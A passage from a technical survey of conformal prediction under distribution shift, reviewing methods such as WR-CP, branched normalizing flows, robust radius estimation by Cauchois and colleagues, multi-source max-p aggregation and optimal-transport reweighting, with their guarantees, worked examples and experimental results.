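$$\sqrt{2L\,\big(\kappa\, W_X + \eta\, W_Y\big)}.$$

$W_X$ is the $W_1$ distance between the calibration and test inputs, and $W_Y$ measures how much the relation between inputs and answers has changed. Both are properties of the data. But κ and η, which measure how strongly each change affects the scores, depend on the model, so training can reduce them.

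WR-CP needs labelled training data from several sources, such as different roads or regions, and assumes that the test distribution is an unknown mixture of them. Training has three steps, repeated in every round:

1. Compute the model's scores on the calibration data and on the data from each source.
2. For each source, reweight the calibration scores by an estimated likelihood ratio of the inputs, so that they represent that source's inputs. The remaining difference from the source's own scores then reflects conditional shift.
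3. Update the model to reduce its prediction error plus β times the sum of the $W_1$ distances between the reweighted calibration scores and each source's scores.

At test time, WR-CP reweights the calibration scores to match the test inputs and takes their ordinary $(1-\alpha)$-quantile. A larger value of the parameter β makes coverage more stable across sources but increases the prediction errors, which makes the sets larger. With β = 0, WR-CP reduces to the weighted method of Tibshirani and colleagues.

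The experiments used one dataset on airfoil noise, three on traffic speed and two on the spread of influenza-like illness. For targets from 10% to 90%, WR-CP's coverage differed from the target by 3.2 percentage points on average. Its sets were 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method, which covers every mixture of the sources by using the largest of their $(1-\alpha)$-quantiles. The comparison therefore does not show how WR-CP would perform against an f-divergence ball. Plain and weighted conformal prediction had smaller sets than WR-CP but less reliable coverage.

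WR-CP produces smaller sets but guarantees coverage of only $1-\alpha-\alpha_D$, where $\alpha_D$ is the largest gap, over all sources, between a source's coverage at the threshold and the coverage predicted for it from the reweighted calibration scores. When Xu and colleagues ran the worst-case method at this same lower target, WR-CP's average advantage in set size shrank from 37% to 26.9%. WR-CP's sets were smaller on four datasets, about the same on the Seattle traffic data and larger on the airfoil data.

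Even this guarantee relies on accurate likelihood ratios. The paper attributes the poor results on the airfoil data, which had five inputs and only 500 calibration points, to estimation errors. Training also uses the calibration scores, so the usual ranking argument no longer applies.

Reweighting still made WR-CP's sets 28% smaller than those of a version without it, because the training didn't have to remove differences that reweighting could handle. The version without reweighting came slightly closer to the target coverage, with an average gap of 2.3 points at α = 0.2, compared with 3.1 for WR-CP.

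Xu and colleagues tried to get small sets with a full guarantee by training with WR-CP and then applying the worst-case threshold, but the two methods combined poorly. The worst-case threshold depends only on the source with the highest quantile, so making the score distributions more similar helps only if it lowers that quantile. The regularization also increases prediction errors, which can raise the quantile.

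### Mapping test data back to the calibration distribution

A newer method transforms the test data and leaves the predictive model unchanged. In *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train an invertible neural network, called a normalizing flow, to make test data resemble the calibration distribution. Unlike the other methods in this section, theirs is meant to give reliable coverage at individual inputs as well as on average.

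The flow has separate branches for inputs and answers because the true answer is unknown at test time. The input branch maps a test input to its counterpart under the calibration distribution. A standard conformal method constructs an interval there, and the inverse of the answer branch maps it back. If the mapping were perfect, the interval would keep whatever coverage it had under the calibration distribution. As with WR-CP, the training data come from several labelled sources, and training minimizes the $W_1$ distance between each transformed source and the calibration data.

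An invertible function of a single number can only stretch, compress or flip the scale of the answers, which is too rigid for many shifts. The main version of the method therefore adds a random number to the answer branch to make the mapping more flexible. The same input can then produce a different prediction set each time unless the user fixes the random seed.

The researchers combined nine datasets into five tasks, including predictions of bike rentals and of the length of stay in intensive care. They measured the largest deviation from 90% coverage in any slice of the input space with at least a tenth of the test data. The flow had the smallest deviation of the six methods compared, and its overall coverage was close to 90%. They used the calibration data to train the flow as well, but keeping the training and calibration data strictly separate gave nearly the same results.

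But the sets can be large. The random number carries no information about which source a test case came from, so the interval has to allow for all of them. This is again a worst-case strategy, but applied at each input. A variant that draws the random number from a different distribution for each source produced much smaller sets, but its coverage was slightly less reliable on some data. The variant only helps if the user knows the source of each test case, as a hospital would know where it admitted a patient.

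The theoretical guarantee is weak when the mapping is imperfect. Average coverage can drop by up to the largest remaining gap between a transformed source and the calibration data, much as in WR-CP. For coverage at individual inputs, averaged over the test distribution, the published bound subtracts $\sqrt{2\kappa L}\,(\eta W + 1/4)$, where $W$ is the remaining $W_1$ distance, κ measures how strongly the score changes with the answer, $L$ is the highest density of the scores at any input, and η relates conditional shift to the whole shift.

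Because of the constant 1/4, this loss does not vanish even if $W$ is zero. For the absolute residual, κ is 1, and with $L = 1$ the bound subtracts 35 percentage points even when the mapping is perfect. Jensen's inequality avoids the constant by giving the bound $\sqrt{2\kappa L\,\eta W}$, which falls to zero with $W$. But no such bound can make up for a shift that the flow cannot represent. The flow's answer branch does not receive the input, so it cannot in general undo a shift whose effect on the answers depends on the input.

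## Estimating the radius from the calibration data alone

Calibration data contain no information about future shifts. The same 1,000 scores could be followed by no change at all or by a shift that makes every prediction fail. Any rule that computes a radius from these scores must therefore assume something about the shift. Cauchois and colleagues assume that future data may look like the worst large subgroup of the present data.

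They motivate this with a thought experiment in which the population is a mixture of several subpopulations. If the prediction sets have 90% coverage within each subpopulation, they also have 90% coverage under any other mixture of the same subpopulations. The worst mixture consists entirely of the subpopulation with the highest scores, as *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) also notes for data from several domains.

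Users rarely have a list of the subpopulations, so Cauchois and colleagues search for regions of the input space where the scores are high. They expect rare groups to have higher scores than average, because training for a low average error gives these groups little weight.

### Worst coverage over large subgroups

Let $\mathcal R$ be a family of regions of the input space and δ a minimum share of the population. The worst coverage of a prediction set $C$ is its lowest coverage in any region that contains at least that share:

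$$\mathrm{WC}(C, \mathcal R, \delta) = \inf\big\{\, P(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in R) \;:\; R \in \mathcal R,\; P(X \in R) \ge \delta \,\big\}.$$

Without the minimum share, a region could shrink until it contained a single missed case, and the worst coverage would be zero. Cauchois and colleagues mostly use slabs, which contain all inputs with $a \le v^{\top}x \le b$ for some direction $v$. They also consider half-spaces, which have only one boundary, and balls. Restricting the population to one of these regions is a pure covariate shift.

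In a hypothetical regression with ten independent Gaussian inputs, the noise has a standard deviation of 3 for the third of cases with the highest values along some direction, and 1 for the rest. The score is the absolute residual and α = 0.1. The plain threshold is 3.13, which covers only 70% of the noisy third. With δ = 1/3, the noisy third is the worst half-space, and a threshold of 4.93 raises its coverage to 90%. Coverage in the whole population is then 96.7%.

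The minimum share also limits how high the threshold can go. If a fraction $m$ of the population falls outside its prediction sets, the miss rate in a region with share δ is at most $m/\delta$, even if all the misses lie there. A threshold with $m = \alpha\delta$ therefore covers every region of that size, whatever its shape. Its level is $1-\alpha\delta$, which corresponds to a chi-square radius of

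$$\frac{\alpha(1-\delta)^2}{\delta(1-\alpha\delta)}.$$

Apart from rounding, no estimate based on subgroups of share δ can exceed this value. The table gives the limits for α = 0.1.

| Smallest subgroup δ | Highest level needed | Chi-square radius | KL radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.950 | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| 1/3 | 0.967 | 0.138 | 0.046 |
| 1/5 | 0.980 | 0.327 | 0.084 |
| 1/10 | 0.990 | 0.818 | 0.144 |

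A chi-square ball needs a radius of 4 to contain the distribution of every group with a 20% share, but a radius of 0.327 is enough to give all such groups 90% coverage. A user who wants to protect every subgroup of a given size can take the level from the table without searching the data. The search is worthwhile because it can show that a lower threshold is enough for the regions in $\mathcal R$. In the example, the search does not lower the threshold because all the misses at the higher threshold lie in the noisy third.

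### Sampling directions of shift

Finding the worst slab over all directions is a non-convex problem, and it becomes intractable when there are many inputs. Along a single direction it is easy. The slabs correspond to runs of consecutive points once the points are in order along $v$, and a known algorithm finds the run with the lowest coverage in linear time. Cauchois and colleagues therefore require good coverage along most directions instead of all of them. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

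1. Draw $k$ random directions from a distribution that represents plausible shifts.
2. For each direction, find the smallest threshold that gives at least $1-\alpha$ coverage in every slab with at least a fraction δ of the calibration points.
3. Choose the smallest threshold that is high enough for a fraction $1-\alpha_v$ of the directions.
4. Convert this threshold into a radius.

With 5,000 directions and $\alpha_v = 0.05$, step 3 selects the 4,750th smallest of the 5,000 thresholds. A user who expects drift along a particular variable, such as time, can give that variable more weight in step 1. Cauchois and colleagues draw directions uniformly when the likely direction of drift is unknown.

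Uniform sampling becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows, because most random directions are then nearly perpendicular to any given direction. With ten inputs, 95% of random directions have a cosine below 0.60 in absolute value with the direction of the noise in the example. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.60, only 60% of the cases in the top third are noisy. With many calibration points and $\alpha_v = 0.05$, the algorithm would set the threshold at about 4.15, which covers 83% of the noisy third. With 100 inputs and only one direction that matters, that coverage would be 76%, not much better than the plain method's 70%.

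Small samples cause an error in the opposite direction. If coverage is 90% everywhere, the observed coverage in a slab of 100 calibration points has a standard deviation of three percentage points, so a search through many slabs will find some with observed coverage well below 90% by chance. Algorithm 1 chooses the threshold from these observed coverages, which makes the threshold too high.

Researchers who use worst-slab coverage to evaluate prediction sets have the same problem. *Knowing what you know* (2020), an earlier paper by Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, computed worst-slab coverage along 1,000 random directions. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) corrects the bias by searching for the worst slab in one part of the test data (for example, a quarter) and measuring its coverage on the rest. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) also warns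 that worst-slab coverage exaggerates coverage failures when test data are scarce.

But *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) finds that the result depends heavily on the sampled directions, and it prefers the biased version, which reveals potential failures more effectively. Algorithm 1 is less sensitive to any single direction because it uses a quantile of the thresholds instead of the largest one, but it may therefore ignore the few directions that matter.

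### What the sampling theorem guarantees

Choosing the threshold from the calibration data invalidates the usual ranking argument, which needs a rank fixed in advance. Theorem 2 of Cauchois and colleagues replaces it with a bound that holds for all regions at once. The theorem assumes independent calibration data and a family of regions with finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different subsets of a sample the family can pick out. For slabs and balls, the VC dimension is on the order of $d$, the number of inputs.

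The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, the sets have nearly $1-\alpha$ coverage in all sufficiently large regions along nearly a fraction $1-\alpha_v$ of directions. Coverage can fall short of $1-\alpha$ by up to

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal R)\log n + t}{\delta n}},$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. The minimum share of the regions rises by a similar term without δ in the denominator, and the fraction of directions falls by $c\sqrt{(1+t)/k}$. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the theorem also limits overprotection: along roughly a fraction $\alpha_v$ of directions, the worst coverage is no more than slightly above $1-\alpha$.

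These bounds are loose at realistic sample sizes. With 5,000 calibration points, a VC dimension of 10, δ = 1/3, a 95% target and $t = 3$, the theorem would guarantee only 72% coverage if $c$ were 1, and only in regions with at least 47% of the population. The theorem justifies the algorithm for large samples, but a user cannot calculate a useful finite-sample guarantee from it.

The theorem also concerns subgroups of the calibration distribution only. It does not support the assumption that the future will resemble one of them.

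### Converting the threshold into a radius

Suppose Algorithm 1 selects the $j$-th smallest of $n$ distinct calibration scores. The matching radius is the largest one for which the worst-case threshold is still that score. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this happens when the raised level equals $j/n$, so the radius is the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions:

$$\hat\rho = d\!\left(1-\alpha,\; \frac{j}{n}\right).$$

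For the 950th of 1,000 scores and α = 0.1, the chi-square radius is $0.05^2/(0.95 \times 0.05) = 0.053$ and the KL radius is 0.021. Both give the same prediction sets. If the search selects the largest calibration score, the formula gives an infinite radius for either divergence, although the threshold remains finite.

The conversion does not change the sets either. The user has already raised the threshold to cover the subgroups, and the radius describes the additional protection that the higher threshold provides. With a chi-square radius of 0.053, the sets have approximately 90% coverage under any shift that changes the score distribution by at most that much, including conditional shifts, which the search did not consider.

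This extra protection depends on how uneven the coverage was. If the user in the noisy regression example divides each residual by the correct local standard deviation, coverage is the same in every region. The worst subgroup then needs no higher threshold, and with enough data the estimated radius falls to zero. The sets are safe against covariate shift, but they would lose coverage as soon as a sensor became less accurate everywhere. A better score therefore gives less protection against conditional shift, although the risk of such a shift is unchanged.

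### Fitting a single direction

Algorithm 2 avoids sampling by estimating the direction in which scores increase. It splits the calibration data into two parts and uses the first to fit a linear regression of the scores on the inputs. The fitted coefficients give the estimated direction $\hat v$. On the second part, the algorithm finds the smallest threshold with at least $1-\alpha$ coverage in every sufficiently large region along $\hat v$, and converts that threshold into a radius as before.

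Cauchois and colleagues give running times of order $nd\min\{n,d\}$ for the regression and $knd$ for sampling. With $d = 10$ inputs, $n = 5{,}000$ calibration points and $k = 5{,}000$ directions, the sampling count is 500 times the regression count.

Their example is a regression in which the noise grows along one direction:

$$Y = \mu(X) + h(v^{\top}X)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise and $h$ is nondecreasing. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the score is the absolute or squared residual from μ, the half-spaces farthest out along $v$ have the lowest coverage at every threshold. With enough data, linear regression of the scores on the inputs recovers this direction. The earlier example with the noisy third fits this model, so Algorithm 2 would approach the threshold of 4.93 even with 100 inputs, where uniform sampling fails.

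Theorem 3 generalizes this. As the sample grows, the worst coverage over all half-spaces with share at least δ converges to $1-\alpha$ or more, and to exactly $1-\alpha$ if ties between scores disappear. The theorem assumes continuous distributions, a score function that converges as the sample grows, and an estimated direction that converges to the right one. Its strongest assumption is that one direction is the worst at every threshold. Scores must increase as the inputs move along it, and no other half-space of at least the same size may have higher scores.

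A separate proposition shows when least squares finds that direction. The inputs must be symmetric in every direction after a linear rescaling, as centered Gaussian inputs are, and they must be correlated with the scores. If the noise is largest at both ends of a direction and smallest in the middle, that correlation is zero, and the fitted direction is random. Algorithm 1 can still find one of the noisy ends, because each end is a slab.

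The published regression has no intercept. Scores such as absolute residuals have a positive average, so if the inputs are not centered, the fitted direction depends partly on the average input. Centering the inputs and scores avoids this.

### Experiments with robust sets

Cauchois and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on the simulation with ten Gaussian inputs, in which they gradually replaced the correct predictor with a wrong one. They used 5,000 calibration and 5,000 test points, squared error as the score, a 95% target, and 20 repetitions. The algorithm drew 5,000 directions, with δ = 1/3 and $\alpha_v = 0.05$. With the correct predictor, no region was truly worse than another, so the slight increase in set size came from chance differences between slabs. These differences were small because each slab had at least 1,667 points.

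The robust sets tolerated moderate errors in the predictor but could not tolerate arbitrarily large ones. The test distribution moved one input's mean by two standard deviations, whereas restricting a Gaussian input to its top third moves its mean by only 1.1. With δ = 1/3 and α = 0.05, the chi-square radius cannot exceed 0.068, so if the residuals are Gaussian, the intervals widen by at most 22%. If the completely wrong predictor's error lies entirely along the shifted input, the robust coverage is at most about 78%, compared with 63% for the plain method.

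Plain conformal prediction had often missed its 95% target on the nine UCI regression datasets when the inputs were tilted. For these datasets, the researchers fixed the chi-square radius at 0.01, roughly the median divergence of the tilts they were about to test. The experiment therefore shows how the ball performs when the user knows the typical size of the shift, but not how well the algorithms estimate that size.

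The robust sets had average coverage above 95% on the five datasets where the plain method had fallen short, even though the shifts on all five were larger than the assumed radius. For a divergence of 0.05, as on puma, the theory guarantees only about 93%, so the actual tilts were less harmful than the worst case. Coverage held even on airfoil, where the divergence was 3.65, far above that radius.

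The shifts on the other four datasets, ailerons, banking, Boston housing and California housing, were even larger than those on most of the first five, and Cauchois and colleagues report restored coverage only for ailerons. They describe the overall results as "not perfect".

The image experiments are the real test of the estimated radii, since nobody designed the shifts to fit the method. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on 70% of the original CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet data and used the other 30% for calibration. They tested on three newer datasets:

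- CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 small images in the ten classes of CIFAR-10.
- QMNIST adds 50,000 handwritten digits to MNIST.
- The chosen version of ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photographs.

The score was the negative logarithm of the estimated label probability. The target coverage was 95% for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 90% for ImageNet, with 20 random splits of each dataset. Cauchois and colleagues used half-spaces as the regions and estimated the radius in three ways: by sampling directions, by regression, and with a classifier that separates the higher half of the scores from the lower half.

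All three robust versions had higher coverage than the plain method, which reached only 88% on CIFAR-10.1 and 80% on ImageNetV2. The three versions also had similar coverage, which Cauchois and colleagues find notable because the new images probably do not satisfy the assumptions behind any of them. This may be partly because, for a given δ, the levels for all three lie in the narrow range between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha\delta$, so the sets can be similar even if the estimated directions differ.

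### Objections to the estimated radius

Aolaritei and colleagues tuned the radius by hand because they found both algorithms too computationally complex and their assumptions too restrictive. The objection about computation applies much more to sampling than to Algorithm 2, which needs one regression and a search along one direction. Their objection to the assumptions is stronger, at least for the claim that a fitted direction is the worst one.

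The finding that coverage was very sensitive to the radius matters to someone who tunes ρ directly. But the two algorithms do not need to search over ρ, because they choose a threshold first and then calculate the radius. Tuning ρ by hand also requires labelled data from the shifted distribution, which a user with only calibration data does not have.

The user still has to choose δ, which is a more basic difficulty. I find a requirement such as "cover every slab with at least a fifth of the patients" easier to discuss with a hospital than a chi-square radius of 0.3. But the user cannot tell from the calibration data whether a fifth is small enough, because that depends on the shift that occurs.

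Coverage losses on real datasets show how small δ may have to be. A drop from 95% to 88%, as on CIFAR-10.1, requires a chi-square shift in the scores of at least 0.103. With subgroups of a third of the calibration data, the estimated radius cannot exceed 0.068, so the ball cannot contain this shift. The estimate could reach 0.103 only if the subgroups were about 26% of the data or less and the coverage failures were concentrated in one of them.

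Larger shifts require much smaller subgroups. *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022) reports 68% coverage instead of 90% on Living-17, a benchmark whose calibration and test images show different kinds of animals within the same broad classes. The table includes this case and the worst of Lee's supply-chain tasks from the pandemic. Its last column gives the largest δ for which the estimated radius could reach the smallest possible shift.

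| Dataset | Target coverage | Plain coverage | Smallest possible chi-square shift | Largest usable δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 95% | 88% | 0.103 | 26% |
| ImageNetV2 | 90% | 80% | 0.111 | 37% |
| Living-17 | 90% | 68% | 0.538 | 14% |
| Worst supply-chain task | 90% | about 13% | 6.6 | 1.5% |

These are necessary conditions for the ball to contain the shift. Robust sets can still have enough coverage when the shift is outside the ball, as on the airfoil data, but the guarantee no longer applies. With 1,000 calibration points, a subgroup of 1.5% has only 15 members, so a search over many such groups would mostly find failures due to chance.

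Cauchois and colleagues call their approach to estimating the shift "well-motivated, but still heuristic", and they describe the right level of robustness as perhaps the most glaring open question. As one alternative, they suggest comparing the calibration inputs with new test inputs, which would give the estimate some information about the actual shift.

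## Setting the radius from other environments, target samples or domain knowledge

If a model has already run at twenty hospitals, we can set the radius using how much its scores changed between sites. We can also set it using labelled cases from the new site or a sensor's data sheet. None of these methods requires assuming that the future will resemble a subgroup of one calibration sample. Sometimes this extra information makes the radius unnecessary.

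### Divergences between past environments

Suppose the user has data from $m$ past environments, such as hospitals or roads, and measures the divergence of each one's score distribution from the calibration distribution. If these environments and the next one are exchangeable, the ranking argument for scores also applies to these divergences. If the user sets the radius to the $\lceil (m+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$-th smallest divergence, the next environment lies inside the ball with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves this for Wasserstein radii, provided that the model used to construct the ball is trained on separate data. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses the same argument to calibrate the radius of a KL ball.

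The total error rate is then at most $\alpha + \delta$, because an error can occur only if the next environment falls outside the ball or the prediction set misses the answer for an environment inside it. For 90% coverage overall with an even split, the user sets both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 0.05. This takes at least 19 environments, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of environments, $m$.

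Successive years are a poor substitute for exchangeable environments. If the scores drift a little farther from the calibration distribution every year, next year's divergence will exceed all the earlier ones. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* warns that dividing the observations of a time series into folds does not justify the ranking argument.

A simpler method ranks thresholds instead of divergences. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, train a model on some of the environments and compute its scores in each of the $m$ others. They find the threshold that plain conformal prediction would use in each of these $m$ environments and take the $\lceil (m+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$-th smallest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this threshold is at least as high as the new environment's own threshold, and the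 prediction sets then contain the true answer for at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the cases observed there.

Apart from sampling error, ranking the environments' $(1-\alpha)$-quantiles gives a threshold no higher than ranking their radii to calibrate a ball, because an environment at divergence $\rho_i$ cannot have a $(1-\alpha)$-quantile above the worst-case quantile for radius $\rho_i$. The ball also protects against other shifts of the same size, but the user may not need that protection if the next environment is exchangeable with the past ones.

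Duchi and colleagues tested their methods on measurements of neurotransmitters, where each electrode is an environment, and on species classification. The prediction sets were often conservative, so they also proposed a way to shrink them with limited information from the new environment.

### A ball around every mixture of sources

Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, keep the ball but replace its center. The test distribution may lie within an f-divergence ρ of any mixture of the source distributions, in whatever proportions. Let $F_1, \dots, F_d$ be the cumulative distribution functions of the scores in the $d$ sources. At a threshold $t$, every mixture has coverage of at least $\min_i F_i(t)$, and a further shift of size ρ can reduce that to $g_\rho(\min_i F_i(t))$ at worst. The worst-case quantile is therefore

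$$\text{Quantile}\big(g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha);\, \min_i F_i\big),$$

which is the largest of the sources' own quantiles at the raised level. With α = 0.1 and a chi-square radius of 0.1, the user finds the 0.961 quantile in each source and takes the highest.

Pooling the sources and putting an ordinary ball around the pool works less well than putting a ball around all mixtures of the sources, which contains every source even at radius zero. A source with share $\lambda$ of the pool has a KL divergence of at most $\log(1/\lambda)$ from it. Zou and Liu state this bound as the exact value, but that is correct only if the sources do not overlap. For two equal sources the bound is 0.69, which exceeds the largest KL radius (0.37) that gives a finite threshold with 1,000 calibration points and α = 0.1.

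To allow for finite samples, Zou and Liu bound the error of each empirical distribution function and raise the level accordingly. This correction is large. With two sources of 1,000 scores each and a radius of zero, it raises the level from 0.9 to 0.962, about as much as protecting against a chi-square shift of 0.1 would.

The ranking argument gives a smaller correction. From each source $i$, with $n_i$ calibration scores, we take the score of rank $\lceil (n_i+1)\,g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and we use the largest of these as the threshold. On average over calibration sets, this threshold has coverage of at least $g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ in every source and hence in every mixture. As with a single source, coverage after the further shift is therefore at least $1-\alpha$. For 90% coverage at radius zero with 1,000 scores per source, the threshold is the largest of the sources' 901st scores.

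Zou and Liu simulated linear regressions with one or two sources, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. The coverage of standard conformal prediction fell below its target at every error rate from 0.05 to 0.3, while that of the corrected sets stayed above it. They ran no experiments on real data because they did not know how to set ρ for existing datasets. With enough environments, a user could form the mixtures from half of them and measure how far the others lie from the nearest mixture.

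### Covering every source on a list

No radius is necessary if the test data can come only from known sources or a mixture of them. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, calibrate each source separately. For a candidate answer $y$, source $k$ gives a p-value, which is the share of its $n_k$ calibration scores that are at least as large as the candidate's score, with the candidate itself included in the count:

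$$p^{(k)}(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_k(X_i, Y_i) \ge s_k(x, y)\}}{n_k + 1}.$$

Max-p aggregation keeps every answer whose largest p-value across the sources is at least $\alpha$, which gives the union of the sources' individual prediction sets. If the test case comes from source $k$, that source's set contains the true answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the union does too. The same holds for any mixture of the sources.

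If all sources use the same score, the union reduces to the familiar worst-case rule of taking the largest of their thresholds, which can give large sets when the sources put their probability on different answers. Yang and Jin therefore ask which sets would be smallest if the distributions were known. At a fixed input $x$, the smallest set with $1-\alpha$ coverage under every source has the form

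$$C^*(x) = \Big\{\, y : \sum_k \lambda_k(x)\, f_k(y \mid x) > 1 \,\Big\},$$

apart from ties at 1. Here $f_k(y \mid x)$ is the density of the answer in source $k$, and $\lambda_k(x) \ge 0$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on coverage in that source. The price is zero for sources that the set covers with room to spare. Where it is positive, coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$, and this happens for at least one source at every input.

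The method estimates the densities and their weights from training data and uses the negative of the weighted sum as a common score. As the samples grow, the max-p sets converge to the optimal ones if the estimates converge and ties are negligible. Bad estimates make the sets larger than necessary, but the sets keep their coverage at any sample size. The optimal sets are the smallest that reach the required coverage at each input. This requirement is stricter than the average coverage that the method guarantees, so sets that aim only for average coverage could be smaller still.

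In simulations with three sources and a 90% target, the learned score made the sets 34% smaller than a plain union did in a six-class problem. In a regression, it made the intervals about 22% narrower. Coverage in the worst source stayed close to 90%. Yang and Jin found the same pattern in satellite images from six world regions, a wealth index for urban and rural areas, and medical use by white and nonwhite patients. In the wealth data, sets calibrated on only urban or only rural areas had coverage as low as about 60% when the test data came from the other.

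The guarantee does not extend to a seventh region. A user can allow for one by putting a divergence ball around each mixture of the six, because the argument that reduces coverage to a yes/no event works for any prediction set. Running max-p aggregation with an error rate of 0.039 instead of 0.1 guarantees 90% coverage for every distribution within a chi-square divergence of 0.1 of some mixture.

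### A labelled sample from the target

A small labelled sample from the test distribution lets the user estimate the distance between its scores and the calibration scores. A guarantee requires an upper confidence bound on this distance, because the estimate may be too low by chance. If the bound fails with probability $\delta$, building the prediction sets for an error rate of $\alpha-\delta$ keeps the total error rate at or below $\alpha$.

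For KL and chi-square, samples alone cannot give a useful upper bound. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) proves that no estimator is consistent for all pairs of distributions, even on a finite set of values. Rare events cause the problem. Suppose one very high score has probability 0.001 under $Q$ and one in a million under $P$. This score adds about 1 to the chi-square divergence, but with 100 target scores and 1,000 calibration scores, there is a 90% chance that neither sample contains it. As the score's probability under $P$ shrinks toward zero, the divergence grows without limit, but the samples look the same.

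Consistent estimation is possible if the likelihood ratio has a known bound $B$, but a user who knows $B$ doesn't need the estimate. Misses can become at most $B$ times as common, so a threshold at level $1-\alpha/B$ is enough to keep the miss rate at or below $\alpha$.

A target sample can still show that a radius is too small. If a threshold with 90% coverage under $P$ covers only 60 of 100 target cases, its true coverage on the target is below about 68% with 95% confidence. A drop from 90% to 68% requires a chi-square divergence of at least 0.5.

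Total variation is no easier to bound from above. It compares $P$ and $Q$ on every possible event, and two samples of continuous scores have no values in common, so the distance between the samples is always 1. Distribution functions compare only events of the form "the score is at most $t$", which are the ones that determine coverage. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality says that, with probability at least $1-d$, the empirical distribution function of $m$ independent scores is nowhere farther from the true one than

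$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/d)}{2m}}.$$

The largest observed gap plus this error for both samples gives an upper bound κ on the true gap. Coverage at any threshold then falls by at most κ, so the user can apply the total variation formula with κ in place of ρ.

The bound is valid but needs a lot of data. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration scores, α = 0.1, and δ = 0.01 is split evenly between the two samples. Even if the two empirical distributions agree perfectly, bringing κ below the remaining error budget of 0.09 takes about 2,400 labelled target cases. With fewer, the threshold is infinite.

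If future data come from the same distribution as the labelled target sample, calibrating directly on that sample is better than using it to set a radius. Nine target scores are enough for a finite threshold with 90% average coverage, whatever the shift was. With 29 scores, using the largest as the threshold gives at least 90% coverage for at least 95% of such samples, because $0.9^{29}$ is less than 0.05.

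Guaranteeing coverage separately for each class requires more labels. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, choose each class's threshold from exact binomial probabilities. For ten classes, 90% coverage in each and 95% confidence overall, their method needs at least 57 labels per class for every threshold to be finite. To estimate all $K$ thresholds within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the total number of labels must grow in proportion to $K\varepsilon^{-2}\log K$, and the method achieves this rate under mild conditions on the score densities.

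*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses target labels to train a second classifier that predicts on which inputs the old model is unreliable. It then uses these predictions to improve coverage where the old model tends to fail, while keeping the prediction sets small. The method makes no assumption about the shift and needs no radius.

A radius is still useful when the labelled sample and the future data come from different places. Labels from one new hospital give some idea of how large a shift to expect at the next, even though the threshold may not carry over. A user can also recalibrate on the new sample and put a small ball around its distribution to allow for later drift.

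### Unlabelled target inputs

Unlabelled inputs are usually much cheaper to collect. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use them to bound the total coverage gap, the average over all targets from 0 to 100% of the absolute difference between coverage under $P$ and under $Q$. If $p$ is the density of the calibration scores, then

$$\text{total gap} \;\le\; \int p(s)\,\big|F_P(s) - F_Q(s)\big|\,ds \;\le\; \max_s p(s)\; W_1(P, Q),$$

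where $F_P$, $F_Q$ and $W_1$ refer to the score distributions.

Computing $F_Q$ directly would take labels. But a classifier assigns a score to every possible label, and the true label's score must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. The distribution functions of these extremes, $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, therefore enclose $F_Q$ from above and below. Two applications of the triangle inequality give a bound without $F_Q$:

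$$\tfrac12 \int p\,\Big(|F_P - F_{\max}| + |F_P - F_{\min}| + F_{\min} - F_{\max}\Big)\,ds.$$

This bound cannot serve as a radius in practice. If $F_P$ also lies between the two extremes, the expression reduces to the average gap between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, which can be large even without any shift. Even if the total coverage gap is small, coverage can still drop sharply at some target levels. Losing ten points of coverage for all targets between 85% and 95%, and none elsewhere, adds only 0.01 to the total. Correia and Louizos also derive a bound for a single target level but found it too loose to be very useful.

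They instead use the bound on the total gap as a training objective, adjusting the weights of the calibration scores to minimize it, and then take the threshold from the weighted scores. A second version replaces the extremes with the score of a label drawn from the model's probabilities and the score of a label drawn uniformly at random. These replacements do not always enclose $F_Q$, but they usually did in the experiments.

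The table gives coverage at a 90% target, with the average number of labels per set in parentheses. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions of increasing severity. Each experiment used 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled target images. The last column shows the results of calibrating with target labels.

| Test data | Plain method | Weights from extremes | Weights from random labels | Target labels |
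|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6% (24) | 85.2% (38) | 88.2% (46) | 90.0% (52) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 78.7% (2.7) | 92.7% (18) | 94.8% (29) | 89.8% (11) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 58.7% (3.3) | 89.4% (72) | 93.5% (123) | 89.9% (80) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 29.8% (3.3) | 74.7% (151) | 84.0% (266) | 89.7% (339) |

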